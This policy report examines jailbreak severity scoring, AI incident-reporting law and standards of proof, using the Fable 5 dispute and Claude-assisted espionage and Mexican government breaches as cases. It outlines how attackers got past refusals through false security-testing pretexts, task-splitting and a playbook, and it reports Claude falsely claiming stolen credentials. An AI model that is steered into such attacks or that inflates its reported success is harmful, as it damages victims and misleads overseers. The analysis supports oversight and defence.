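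Scoring errors are more serious because a capability gain of 0 makes the whole rating CJS-0. If the correct gain is 1 and each of two assessors independently has a 10% chance of scoring it 0, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them does. That assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0, while the other adds up all four axes. Training and clearer examples would reduce such errors, and Anthropic would do well to focus its examples on the boundary between no gain and a slight one.

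Some axes are also much easier to measure than others. Testers can count how many types of attack a technique works on and how many retries it needs. For discoverability, they can record how long an independent team takes to find the technique, or use a cost estimate like those in FAR.AI's leaderboard. Capability gain can determine the whole rating, but measuring it requires the comparison with an unsafeguarded model and the best alternative. In the first days of a dispute, it will usually be the least well measured of the four.

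Assessors can also disagree because they use different baselines, and better training cannot fix this. Two careful assessors can agree on every fact about a jailbreak and still score it differently because one compares it with vulnerability scanners and the other with Kimi K2.7. Anthropic says assessors should use the tools available at the time of the assessment as the baseline, but this leaves open which of those tools count.

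Publishing the baseline with the rating would solve much of the problem. An assessor could report that a bypass is CJS-0 compared with open-weight models and CJS-2 compared with ordinary scanners. Readers who disagree about the right baseline could then see how much the choice changes the rating, if at all.

### When developers rate their own models

Developers know the most about their own safeguards because they have the logs and the unsafeguarded model, and can run a technique thousands of times in an afternoon. But they lose customers and money when a rating is high. Researchers can send potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, but Anthropic reviews the submissions. At the end of June, Anthropic said every jailbreak reported so far had been minor.

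That verdict may well have been right, but outsiders have reasons to want a second opinion. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, describes what happens when an outside group reports a jailbreak. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several large developers before release and so has better contacts than most outside groups. Even so, companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act on any particular report. FAR.AI would gain if outside testers had more influence, but it is describing first-hand experience.

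The GPT-5.5 case shows how a company's grading can affect what the public learns. After the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI made changes and said outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked all "verified high-severity" cyber jailbreaks. That assurance depends on who verified the jailbreaks and who decided which were high-severity. A jailbreak rated medium could still work without making the statement false. Transformer reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so it could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

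The ban on lowering a CJS rating gives some protection against this kind of bias, since a company can't use its discretion to reduce the total. But it doesn't protect the four scores themselves. A developer that wanted a lower rating could choose a strong baseline, argue for a capability gain of zero, and end the assessment there without breaking any rule.

A sensible safeguard would be for the developer and an outside assessor to score the same jailbreak separately, each submitting scores before seeing the other's. If they differed on a single axis, that would show what to test next. Each pair of scores would also provide evidence of how well assessors agree, which CJS lacks. Resilient Cyber goes further and proposes moving the scale itself to a body such as the security foundation OWASP, arguing that a scale run by the companies it judges will lack credibility. The newsletter's author discloses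 being a founding member of a competing project, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic is also represented among the project's founding members, so the two efforts could conceivably merge.

### What happened to CVSS

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has scored software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave software makers, customers and regulators a common way to describe how severe a flaw is, but many of them went on to use it for decisions it could not support.

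FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification divides the score into base, threat, environmental and supplemental metrics. The base metrics measure how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do, using only characteristics that stay constant over time and across users. The threat and environmental metrics let organisations adjust the result for their own circumstances, but most didn't. The US government set repair deadlines mainly by base scores, and much of the private sector did the same, according to Resilient Cyber.

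A CVSS base score describes how bad a flaw could be, but the people who had to repair thousands of flaws needed to know which ones attackers would actually use. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research published by the ACM, a computing society, which found that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The newsletter has campaigned against this use of CVSS for years, so it isn't a neutral source. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA reached a similar conclusion, and its directive BOD 26-04 replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a different method.

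Specialists built two additions to fill the gap. One, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the probability that someone will exploit a particular flaw within the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 variables, with data from companies that observe attacks on the internet. According to figures that Resilient Cyber quotes, an organisation using the third version of EPSS could cover the same amount of risk as with CVSS for one-eighth of the repair work. But the estimate can't show how much an attack would harm a particular organisation.

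The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CISA adopted, uses a decision tree instead of a total score. An organisation answers questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and the answers lead to a recommended response. The method needs good data about each flaw, which are still incomplete.

CJS avoids one weakness of CVSS base scores because its ratings can change as better tools and the spread of techniques alter capability gain and discoverability. But none of its four axes covers whether anyone is using the jailbreak. A public technique that criminals use every day would get the same score as an otherwise similar one that they have ignored, unless an assessor raised the score because of the misuse. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a related criticism of tests that measure only what a model can do. It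 argues that security researchers have put a lot of effort into capabilities that never became practical threats, and that a proper assessment also needs to cover how attackers operate and what damage they would do.

An equivalent of EPSS for jailbreaks would need records of which techniques attackers try and which they keep using. Most of those records are available only to developers, and no developer sees its rivals' traffic. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets them pool the data, but the data would still miss attacks on open-weight models that people run on their own hardware, where developers can't see them.

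Resilient Cyber also argues that ratings should reflect where a model is running, because jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than jailbreaking a model that controls a company's servers. This matters a lot when attackers hijack someone else's system. It matters less in a case like Fable 5, where the concern was that attackers would use their own accounts to get help with hacking, and the help would be the same wherever the model ran.

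A decision tree would have suited the June dispute better than a total score. The first question could be whether the jailbreak gives attackers help that they cannot get from tools nobody can withdraw. If it doesn't, the developer repairs the safeguard on its ordinary schedule. If it does, the next questions are how many attackers could obtain the technique and how quickly the developer can stop it. If nobody knows, as with Amazon's technique on difficult targets, the next step can be a test with a deadline. CJS has no score for "unknown", so an assessor who lacks evidence on capability gain must guess a number or leave the jailbreak unrated.

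## When does a jailbreak count as an incident, and how is real harm proved?

A severity rating estimates what a jailbreak would let an attacker do, not whether anyone has done it. Reports of jailbreaks often don't distinguish between a weakness in a safeguard, an attempt to exploit it, and actual harm. The Fable 5 dispute concerned only a weakness, since nobody alleged that an attacker had used it. The distinction matters legally because the main laws on AI incidents require developers to report certain kinds of harm but mostly don't cover weaknesses or failed attempts.

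### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Since 2024 it has defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under these definitions, a jailbreak that nobody has misused is at most a hazard, and one that unlocks only harmless code review may not be a hazard at all.

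Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, developed a finer classification for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. They require an AI system, an identifiable victim, a harm, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and that harm. A case is a "harm event" if the harm occurred, a "near miss" if it was imminent but did not occur, and an "issue" if it might occur later. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to score the severity of harm in each case in the same database. Those scores can't be more reliable than the reports they are based on, many of which are news stories.

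CSET requires a direct link between the AI system and the harm, which is a stricter test than the OECD's "directly or indirectly". Suppose a jailbroken model explains a software flaw to a criminal, who writes an attack and sells it to a gang that uses it to shut down a factory. The OECD would probably count this as an incident because the model contributed indirectly, but a CSET analyst might not.

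### What European law requires

The EU AI Act follows the OECD on this point. European Commission's *Article 3* gives the legal definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
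- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are harms that have already happened. The Act creates two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers only that article. Amendments in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, so it matters more in a dispute about a model like Fable 5. It requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay".

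The Act doesn't specify how many days that allows, but the EU's code of practice does, in a chapter reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
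|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread while officials wait for the report. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough, so the developer must report even if no one has proved causation. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any "circumventions" of safeguards, so a jailbreak would appear there.

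The code sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks, but the Act's definition doesn't mention them. If intruders copied a company's files and damaged nothing, the theft would have to count as serious harm to property or as a breach of rights such as data protection to qualify. The code gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a developer could argue that a small intrusion isn't reportable. A developer might also argue that only large-scale harm counts. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that descriptions of the risks from general-purpose models refer to "major accidents" and disruption of critical sectors, which is closer to what the OECD calls an AI disaster. But the code sets a deadline for the death of one person, which suggests that its drafters also had smaller events in mind.

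### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a figure that developers seldom publish. They share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

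- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can occur without harm. It concerns a model deceiving its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a user manipulates the model. To count as an incident, harm from a jailbreak would normally have to qualify as a catastrophic risk that materialised. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological,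 radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

That last condition would apparently exclude a cyberattack that a criminal planned with a jailbroken model and supervised step by step, even if it caused $2 billion in damage, because a human was in charge. The same attack would probably count if the criminal had left the model to run it alone.

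The two laws also allow a version of the argument that the same information was available elsewhere. They exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a textbook or a website but not to another company's chatbot. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 and other models could identify the same flaws would not have met this test, although public records of the known flaws might have.

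California gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the New York law, a developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

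### One jailbreak under five schemes

Suppose a researcher privately tells a developer that its newest model will write a working attack on a hospital's scheduling software if the request is reworded. The researcher has tried the attack only on a private copy of the software. The developer searches its logs and finds nobody else using the technique. The model is large enough for all three laws to apply, and the developer follows the EU code.

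| Scheme | What the event counts as | Who must report it, to whom and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | A hazard, if a real attack is plausible | Nobody. The definitions create no duties. |
| CSET | An issue, because no harm is imminent | Nobody. Analysts classify cases that others have reported. |
| EU AI Act and code | Possibly a near miss, but not a serious incident | Nobody has to file an incident report. The developer may have to update the AI Office on the model's risks. |
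| California SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | Not a critical safety incident | Nobody, even after the law takes effect |

The possible duty in the EU row comes from another part of the code. Before releasing a model, the developer gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a jailbreak has materially undermined this explanation, it must update the report "within a reasonable amount of time" and share the new version within five business days of confirming it. The developer is the first to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The AI Office might hear about a universal jailbreak weeks after the developer did, and would probably never hear about a trivial one.

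The researcher has no duty to tell any government, but the code gives some protection to independent evaluators who have access through its testing arrangements. If they follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer generally can't block publication for more than 30 business days. A developer can also promise more than the law requires, as Anthropic did in June when it agreed to notify the US government promptly of significant jailbreaks.

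Suppose a criminal learns the technique and attacks a real hospital. If the hospital's defences stop the attack, CSET would probably record a near miss, the OECD would still classify it as a hazard, and none of the three laws would require an incident report. If the attack shuts down the scheduling system for three days and a patient dies as a result, the EU code gives the developer five days to report the breach and ten to report the death. If the disruption is irreversible, it has only two days to report. In California and New York, the developer would still not have to report anything, because one death is far below the threshold. Neither statute defines loss of control, but a model carrying out its user's instructions would not normally qualify.

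### Tracing harm back to a model

All these duties depend on somebody discovering that a model was involved. The developer's logs are usually the best evidence, since they record the account, the requests, the answers and the times. If a person only chatted with the model, the logs don't record what that person did next. If the model worked as an agent and ran commands itself, the logs also contain each reply from the target's computers, because those replies pass through the conversation. They are more reliable evidence than the model's own summary of its success.

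Victims' computers hold evidence of the break-in, such as malicious files, stolen passwords and the addresses of the machines that connected. But code rarely shows whether a model wrote it, or which one. The strongest evidence is a match between the developer's logs and the victim's computers. If a log shows a model writing an unusual script at 2:10 p.m. and the same script appears on a company's server at 2:25, coincidence is unlikely. However, victims often discover intrusions late, and Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for only 30 days, so the logs may already be gone. The EU code requires developers to keep incident records for five years, but not to keep every conversation in case one becomes relevant.

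Seized devices can connect an account to a person. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the answers contained information already public online. The police evidence established that he sought the model's help, but not that he needed it.

Confessions can reveal intent, which is often the hardest thing to infer from a log. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man who admitted using chatbots to create ransomware while hiding his purpose from them. He received a suspended sentence, and police had not confirmed any damage from the program, so the case proved only an attempt to misuse AI models. Confessions can also mislead, because a defendant may want to impress people or shift blame to the chatbot.

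### Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on what it called the first large cyberattack that AI had carried out mostly by itself. It said that in mid-September it had detected a group using its programming tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group broke into a small number of the organisations. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that there were as many as four break-ins.

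Anthropic described the jailbreak in general terms. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that humans stepped in at only four to six important decisions per campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. This is a good reason to check a model's claims of success against evidence from the target.

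Many security specialists were sceptical because outsiders could check almost none of this. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish transcripts. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that help other defenders look for the same intruder. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who complained about this omission. Others suspected marketing, since a story about a model hacking governments also makes the model look capable. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the day after publication to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

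Anthropic said it had banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company could check parts of its account. In December Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, answered questions about the campaign at a congressional hearing. There is also a reasonable defence for not publishing the indicators. The attackers mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools, whose traces would look much the same whether a person or Claude was running them. Publishing them might have helped confirm the break-ins but would have revealed little about how much of the work Claude did.

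The defence justifies that one omission but doesn't resolve the larger complaint. The claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work rests on logs that only Anthropic holds and on its unpublished method of calculating Claude's share. An independent examiner could have read a sample of those logs under a confidentiality agreement and published a conclusion without naming any victim. Without such a check, the percentage deserves less trust than the report's claim that attackers jailbroke Claude and used it against real targets, which is credible partly because admitting it was embarrassing for Anthropic.

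The reporting rules would also treat this campaign differently. Under the EU code, a serious breach like this would require an initial report within five days, about halfway through Anthropic's ten-day investigation. SB 53 was not yet in force, but even if it had been, it probably would not have required a report, because humans directed the operation and nobody has described harm anywhere near its threshold.

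### The Mexican government breaches

A case that became public in February 2026 began with evidence from outside the developer. Bloomberg reported that Gambit Security, an Israeli company, had found records of a hacker's conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. The attacks began in December and lasted about a month. According to Gambit, the hacker stole about 150 gigabytes of data, including files on taxpayers and voters.

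The conversations documented the jailbreak itself. The hacker claimed to be taking part in an authorised bug-bounty programme, and Claude objected when told to delete logs and hide its activity. The hacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past the refusals. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved.

This is better evidence of misuse than the espionage report offered, because an outside company found the conversations and the developer then acted on them. The harm is less certain. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Victims have reasons to deny a breach, and Gambit, which sells security products, benefits from publicity. Each agency could settle the matter by comparing a sample of the stolen files with its own records.

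### Did the model's help change the outcome?

Even with a proven break-in and a full set of logs, the attacker might have succeeded without the model. Uplift trials offer a way to estimate how likely this is. If a proportion p₁ of attackers succeed with the model and p₀ succeed with only their other tools, the share of successes that depended on the model is:

share due to the model = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

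If access to the model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, half of the successful attacks made with it would have failed without it. This calculation assumes that real attackers resemble the people in the trial and that the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The result is an average, so it cannot show whether a particular attack needed the model.

Investigators of a particular attack need evidence about the sequence of events. The case that the jailbreak helped would be strong if the attacker's records showed a week of failed attempts, then a request to the jailbroken model, an answer containing the missing step, and, an hour later, a successful break-in that used that step. Investigators could then give the same problem to the other tools the attacker had. If those tools solved it easily, the attacker would probably have got in anyway.

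Anthropic's 80 to 90% figure measures the share of the work that Claude did, so it doesn't show how much difference Claude made. A state-sponsored group could presumably have assigned people to the same work. But the group may not have had enough skilled people to attack 30 organisations at once, in which case Claude mainly increased the number of targets the group could attempt. Supporting that would require evidence about the group's size and earlier campaigns, which Anthropic did not publish.

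### What no known harm shows

Developers often defend a model by saying that nobody has reported any harm from a jailbreak. How much this shows depends on how likely misuse is to be noticed. If each misuse has a chance d of coming to light, the chance that k misuses all go unnoticed is (1 − d)^k. When d is 50%, five misuses would all go unnoticed only 3% of the time, so the absence of reports is reasonable evidence that there have been no more than about four. When d is 10%, 28 misuses would all go unnoticed about 5% of the time, and when d is 1%, the same is true of nearly 300.

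Nobody knows the value of d, and it certainly varies. It is higher for a criminal who demands a ransom, which reveals the crime, than for a spy who copies files and tries to leave no trace. The calculation also treats detections as independent, but a group that has learned to avoid a developer's monitoring will probably avoid it every time. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' own analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. They add that individual cases of AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but systematic data on how common they are remains limited.

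Official statistics will fill only a small part of this gap. California is due to publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. The legal threshold is so high that thousands of smaller crimes could occur in a year with no entries. In the EU, the code's deadlines start only once a developer knows that its model was involved, so a developer will report few incidents if it rarely detects them.

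The absence of complaints is much more informative when someone has searched for uses of a particular technique. Fable 5 was public for only about three days before the June shutdown, and Anthropic still had all the traffic from those days when it published its account on June 30. Its staff could have searched every conversation for requests resembling Amazon's and checked what the users did with the answers. Publishing the result, with the search method and an estimate of how many such requests it would miss, would have provided far better evidence than the absence of complaints alone. No company can run that search on an open-weight model that attackers have downloaded, because the conversations stay on the attackers' machines.

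## How strong should the evidence be before a model is restricted?

Officials usually have to decide what to do about a jailbreak before anyone can show that it has caused harm. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before they may act. To convict someone in an American criminal trial, jurors must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, while in most civil cases a claim only has to be more likely true than not. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. While people are unsure, the model stays available if the government has to prove that the jailbreak is dangerous, but the developer has to withdraw it if the developer must prove that the model is safe.

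The June 2026 order on Fable 5 shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic in an afternoon. Before the order, the company was free to offer the model unless someone stopped it. After it, Anthropic had to persuade the Commerce Department to grant a licence before it could serve any foreign national.

### Calculating a threshold

Restricting a model is worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the claim is true, H is the harm that the restriction would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the restriction, which people pay whether or not the claim is true. Dividing both sides by H gives the threshold:

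p > C ÷ H

H includes only harm that withdrawing the model would prevent. If attackers would switch to an open-weight model, withdrawing this one prevents very little harm, however severe their attacks. The downside of withdrawal includes lost sales, lost work, and any attacks that defenders would have stopped with the model's help.

Suppose a jailbreak would lead to $100 million of harm over the next 30 days if the claim is true. These figures are invented.

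| Step | Cost | Harm prevented if the claim is true | Probability needed to beat doing nothing | Probability needed to beat the next milder step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the classifier | $1 million | $80 million | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| Block some uses for a month | $9 million | $90 million | 10% | 80% |
| Withdraw the model for a month | $60 million | $100 million | 60% | No probability is high enough |

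Withdrawing the model costs $51 million more than blocking some uses and prevents only $10 million more harm, so even certainty would not justify it. An official who compared withdrawal only with doing nothing would mistakenly withdraw the model at a probability of 60%. If the jailbreak could do ten times as much damage, however, the thresholds in the last column would fall to about 0.1%, 8% and 51%, and withdrawal could be the best choice.

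The probability has to cover all four parts of the claim: the named model wrote the output, a safeguard failed, the output is useful for harm, and attackers could not have got it elsewhere. If an official is 80% sure of the first part, and 80% sure of each later part assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. That is more than enough to justify a patch but less than the 51% needed in the more dangerous example. The likelihood that anyone would use the jailbreak belongs in the estimate of H.

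The threshold is also lower when a step can be reversed. Suppose withdrawing the model costs $2 million a day and testers can settle the claim in five days. If officials restore the model as soon as a test clears it, a mistaken withdrawal costs $10 million instead of $60 million, and a correct one still leaves society $40 million better off. Withdrawal is better than doing nothing if the probability that the claim is true is above 20%.

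But officials could also leave the model up during the test. Compared with leaving it up, a five-day pause costs $10 million and prevents only the harm of those five days. If the harm would be spread evenly over the month, the pause would prevent about $17 million of it, and the threshold is again 60%. If half the harm would come in the first five days, the threshold is 20%. A short pause therefore needs less proof mainly when the harm would come quickly.

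Nobody is likely to know H to within a factor of ten, and an error in H changes the threshold by the same factor. The calculation still helps identify what people disagree about. Two people who argue about how strong the evidence is may agree on the probability but disagree about how much harm a restriction would prevent.

### From test results to expected harm

One way to estimate that harm is to start from a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous, or that its safeguards stop attackers from using a dangerous ability, and a jailbreak weakens only the second argument.

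Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument about safeguards for an imaginary developer. They calculate the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from each success, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates the risk R with and without its assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

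Safeguards reduce this risk by wasting attackers' time. If attackers make Q requests a day, r requests take r ÷ Q days on an unsafeguarded model. Getting the same requests past the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, so

p_safeguarded(r ÷ Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r ÷ Q)

In other words, attackers make the same progress but reach each point later, and some give up first.

To measure E(r), the developer pays a red team to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes. Graders score every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. The red team's members should be more skilled than the attackers they stand in for. They should not own shares in the developer, since they would then profit from failing to get answers. A separate test measures how long it takes to get around an account ban,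 and the developer adds that time to the total.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 50 attempts a year, each success does $200 million of damage, and everyone gives up after 60 days.

| Situation | Days spent evading safeguards | Days left for the attack | Chance of success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 60 | 1% | $100 million |
| Safeguards working | 40 | 20 | 2% | $200 million |
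| Narrow jailbreak | 30 | 30 | 2.5% | $250 million |
| Universal jailbreak | 0 | 60 | 5% | $500 million |

The narrow jailbreak adds $50 million a year to the harm expected with working safeguards, or about $4 million a month. The universal one adds $300 million a year, or $25 million a month. Those monthly figures are estimates of H for a perfect repair that lasts a month. A repair that cost $5 million a month would be worthwhile for the universal jailbreak if the claim were more than 20% likely to be true, but it would not be worthwhile for the narrow one even if the claim were certain to be true.

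Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release and correct any dangerous weakness within a month, by improving safeguards or, "in an extreme case", restricting access. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a correction within one month came soon enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and warn that it would be too slow if attackers could do large-scale harm within days.

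That warning matters for a dispute like the one over Fable 5. The model by Clymer and colleagues assumes that a serious attempt takes a novice at least two weeks, but AI agents have solved each of the hacking challenges in RAND's trial in under an hour. It also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, and it leaves out foreign intelligence services. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and caution that very pessimistic inputs risk "crying wolf".

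Even a rough safety case would make a dispute easier to settle, because the developer would have to state before release how long its safeguards should delay an attacker. A claimant could then show that a technique shortens that delay, for example from 40 days to 30, or to none. Without such a figure, the parties argue about whether the technique counts as a "jailbreak".

### The case for acting on early signs

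A government can restore access to a model within hours, but nobody can take back stolen files or recall an engineered virus once it has spread. Waiting for proof also gives attackers time to find the technique themselves. Amazon's researchers found their technique within two days of Fable 5's launch, so a hostile intelligence service could plausibly have done the same without telling anyone.

The developer also holds most of the evidence. If officials must prove danger before acting, the developer can keep selling the model while it disputes the officials' evidence, and it gains by sharing its own slowly. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to share its evidence quickly.

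An export attorney quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* is persuaded by the case that officials who think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities should stop access first and judge the technical merits later. David Sacks, who argued the government's side in public, made the moral version of this argument. He complained that Anthropic had always said safety came first but had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

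A large enough imagined harm can justify any restriction. As the harm H grows, the threshold C ÷ H approaches zero, and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe seems to be enough to withdraw every capable model. Anyone proposing a restriction should therefore have to explain how the specific technique would lead to the catastrophe and how the specific restriction would prevent it.

Shifting the burden of proof to the developer is also fair only if the developer knows what it has to disprove, because it cannot usefully search its logs for a technique that nobody has described. Anthropic says it had to infer which report prompted the order.

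### The case for proportionate action

Anthropic argued in its June 12 statement that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It had designed Fable 5's defences on that assumption, aiming to keep the easy jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very hard to develop, and use monitoring to catch what got through. On this view, finding a narrow jailbreak shows only that the system has a weakness its designers expected.

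Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose 5% of frontier models have a dangerous weakness, and testers can find a narrow jailbreak in all of those and in 95% of the others. Finding one raises the probability of danger from 5% to 5.2%. Now suppose testers try a jailbreak on hard tasks that no available alternative can do, and it succeeds for 60% of the dangerous models and 2% of the rest. A success raises the probability from 5% to 61%. Officials who want to act quickly would therefore do better to run one hard test than to collect more narrow jailbreaks.

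A restriction also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that had built Fable 5 into coding tools, sales platforms or automated workflows to expect interruptions, even if all their staff were American. Replacing the model could require new checks on data handling and customer contracts. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do, and if that delayed repairs, the order may have caused some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

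This argument is strong against withdrawing a model, but much weaker against a patch or a quick test, which would not halt anyone's releases. It also doesn't show that any given jailbreak is harmless. If every frontier model could be turned into a serious weapon, halting all releases might be right. Anthropic therefore also needed to claim that its safeguards made Fable 5 about as risky as models already on the market. That claim depends on the comparison tests, not on how common jailbreaks are.

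### Demanding a model that nobody can jailbreak

White House officials told Anthropic that they would approve Fable's release only if nobody could jailbreak it, according to Wired reporting relayed in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026). The exact terms of the demand are uncertain because Park's account is second-hand and treats Fable as unreleased.

Security researchers answered that current technology cannot meet such a condition. A language model has no list of forbidden subjects that a developer could block, and its behaviour comes from billions of numerical connections that a new prompt may affect in unexpected ways. Park compares the demand to finding every bug in a program before anyone attacks it, and points out that Anthropic would have to prove a negative. The 3/n rule supports the same conclusion, because no number of failed attempts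 brings the upper limit to zero.

Given the researchers' answer, officials cannot expect a guarantee, but they can still set a demanding standard. They could require, for example, that skilled testers need at least 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak, which is a test a developer could pass or fail. In the end the government did not insist on perfection. It lifted the controls five days after Park's article, even though the new classifier did not stop every attempt with Amazon's technique, according to Anthropic's own figure in Poireault's report.

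### What the law requires

US export control law requires the least evidence. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department normally sends these letters to chip exporters about particular foreign customers, and can send them for activities it finds "may involve" weapons of mass destruction. That is a low standard, and the department does not have to publish its grounds. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve such a letter, S&P Global reported. Granting Anthropic a licence can therefore involve more agencies than requiring one did.

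Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two authorities that Commerce cited. One is a rule about military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, although the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The other is a section of Title 50 of the U.S. Code that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. As written, that section applies to technologies identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period and consider how far other countries have developed the same technology. Kimi K2.7 would be directly relevant to that inquiry, which a challenger could argue the department skipped.

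Getting a court to hear that argument is difficult. The U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, including those that let judges strike down agency decisions as arbitrary. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but judges would then examine the department's authority more than the strength of its evidence.

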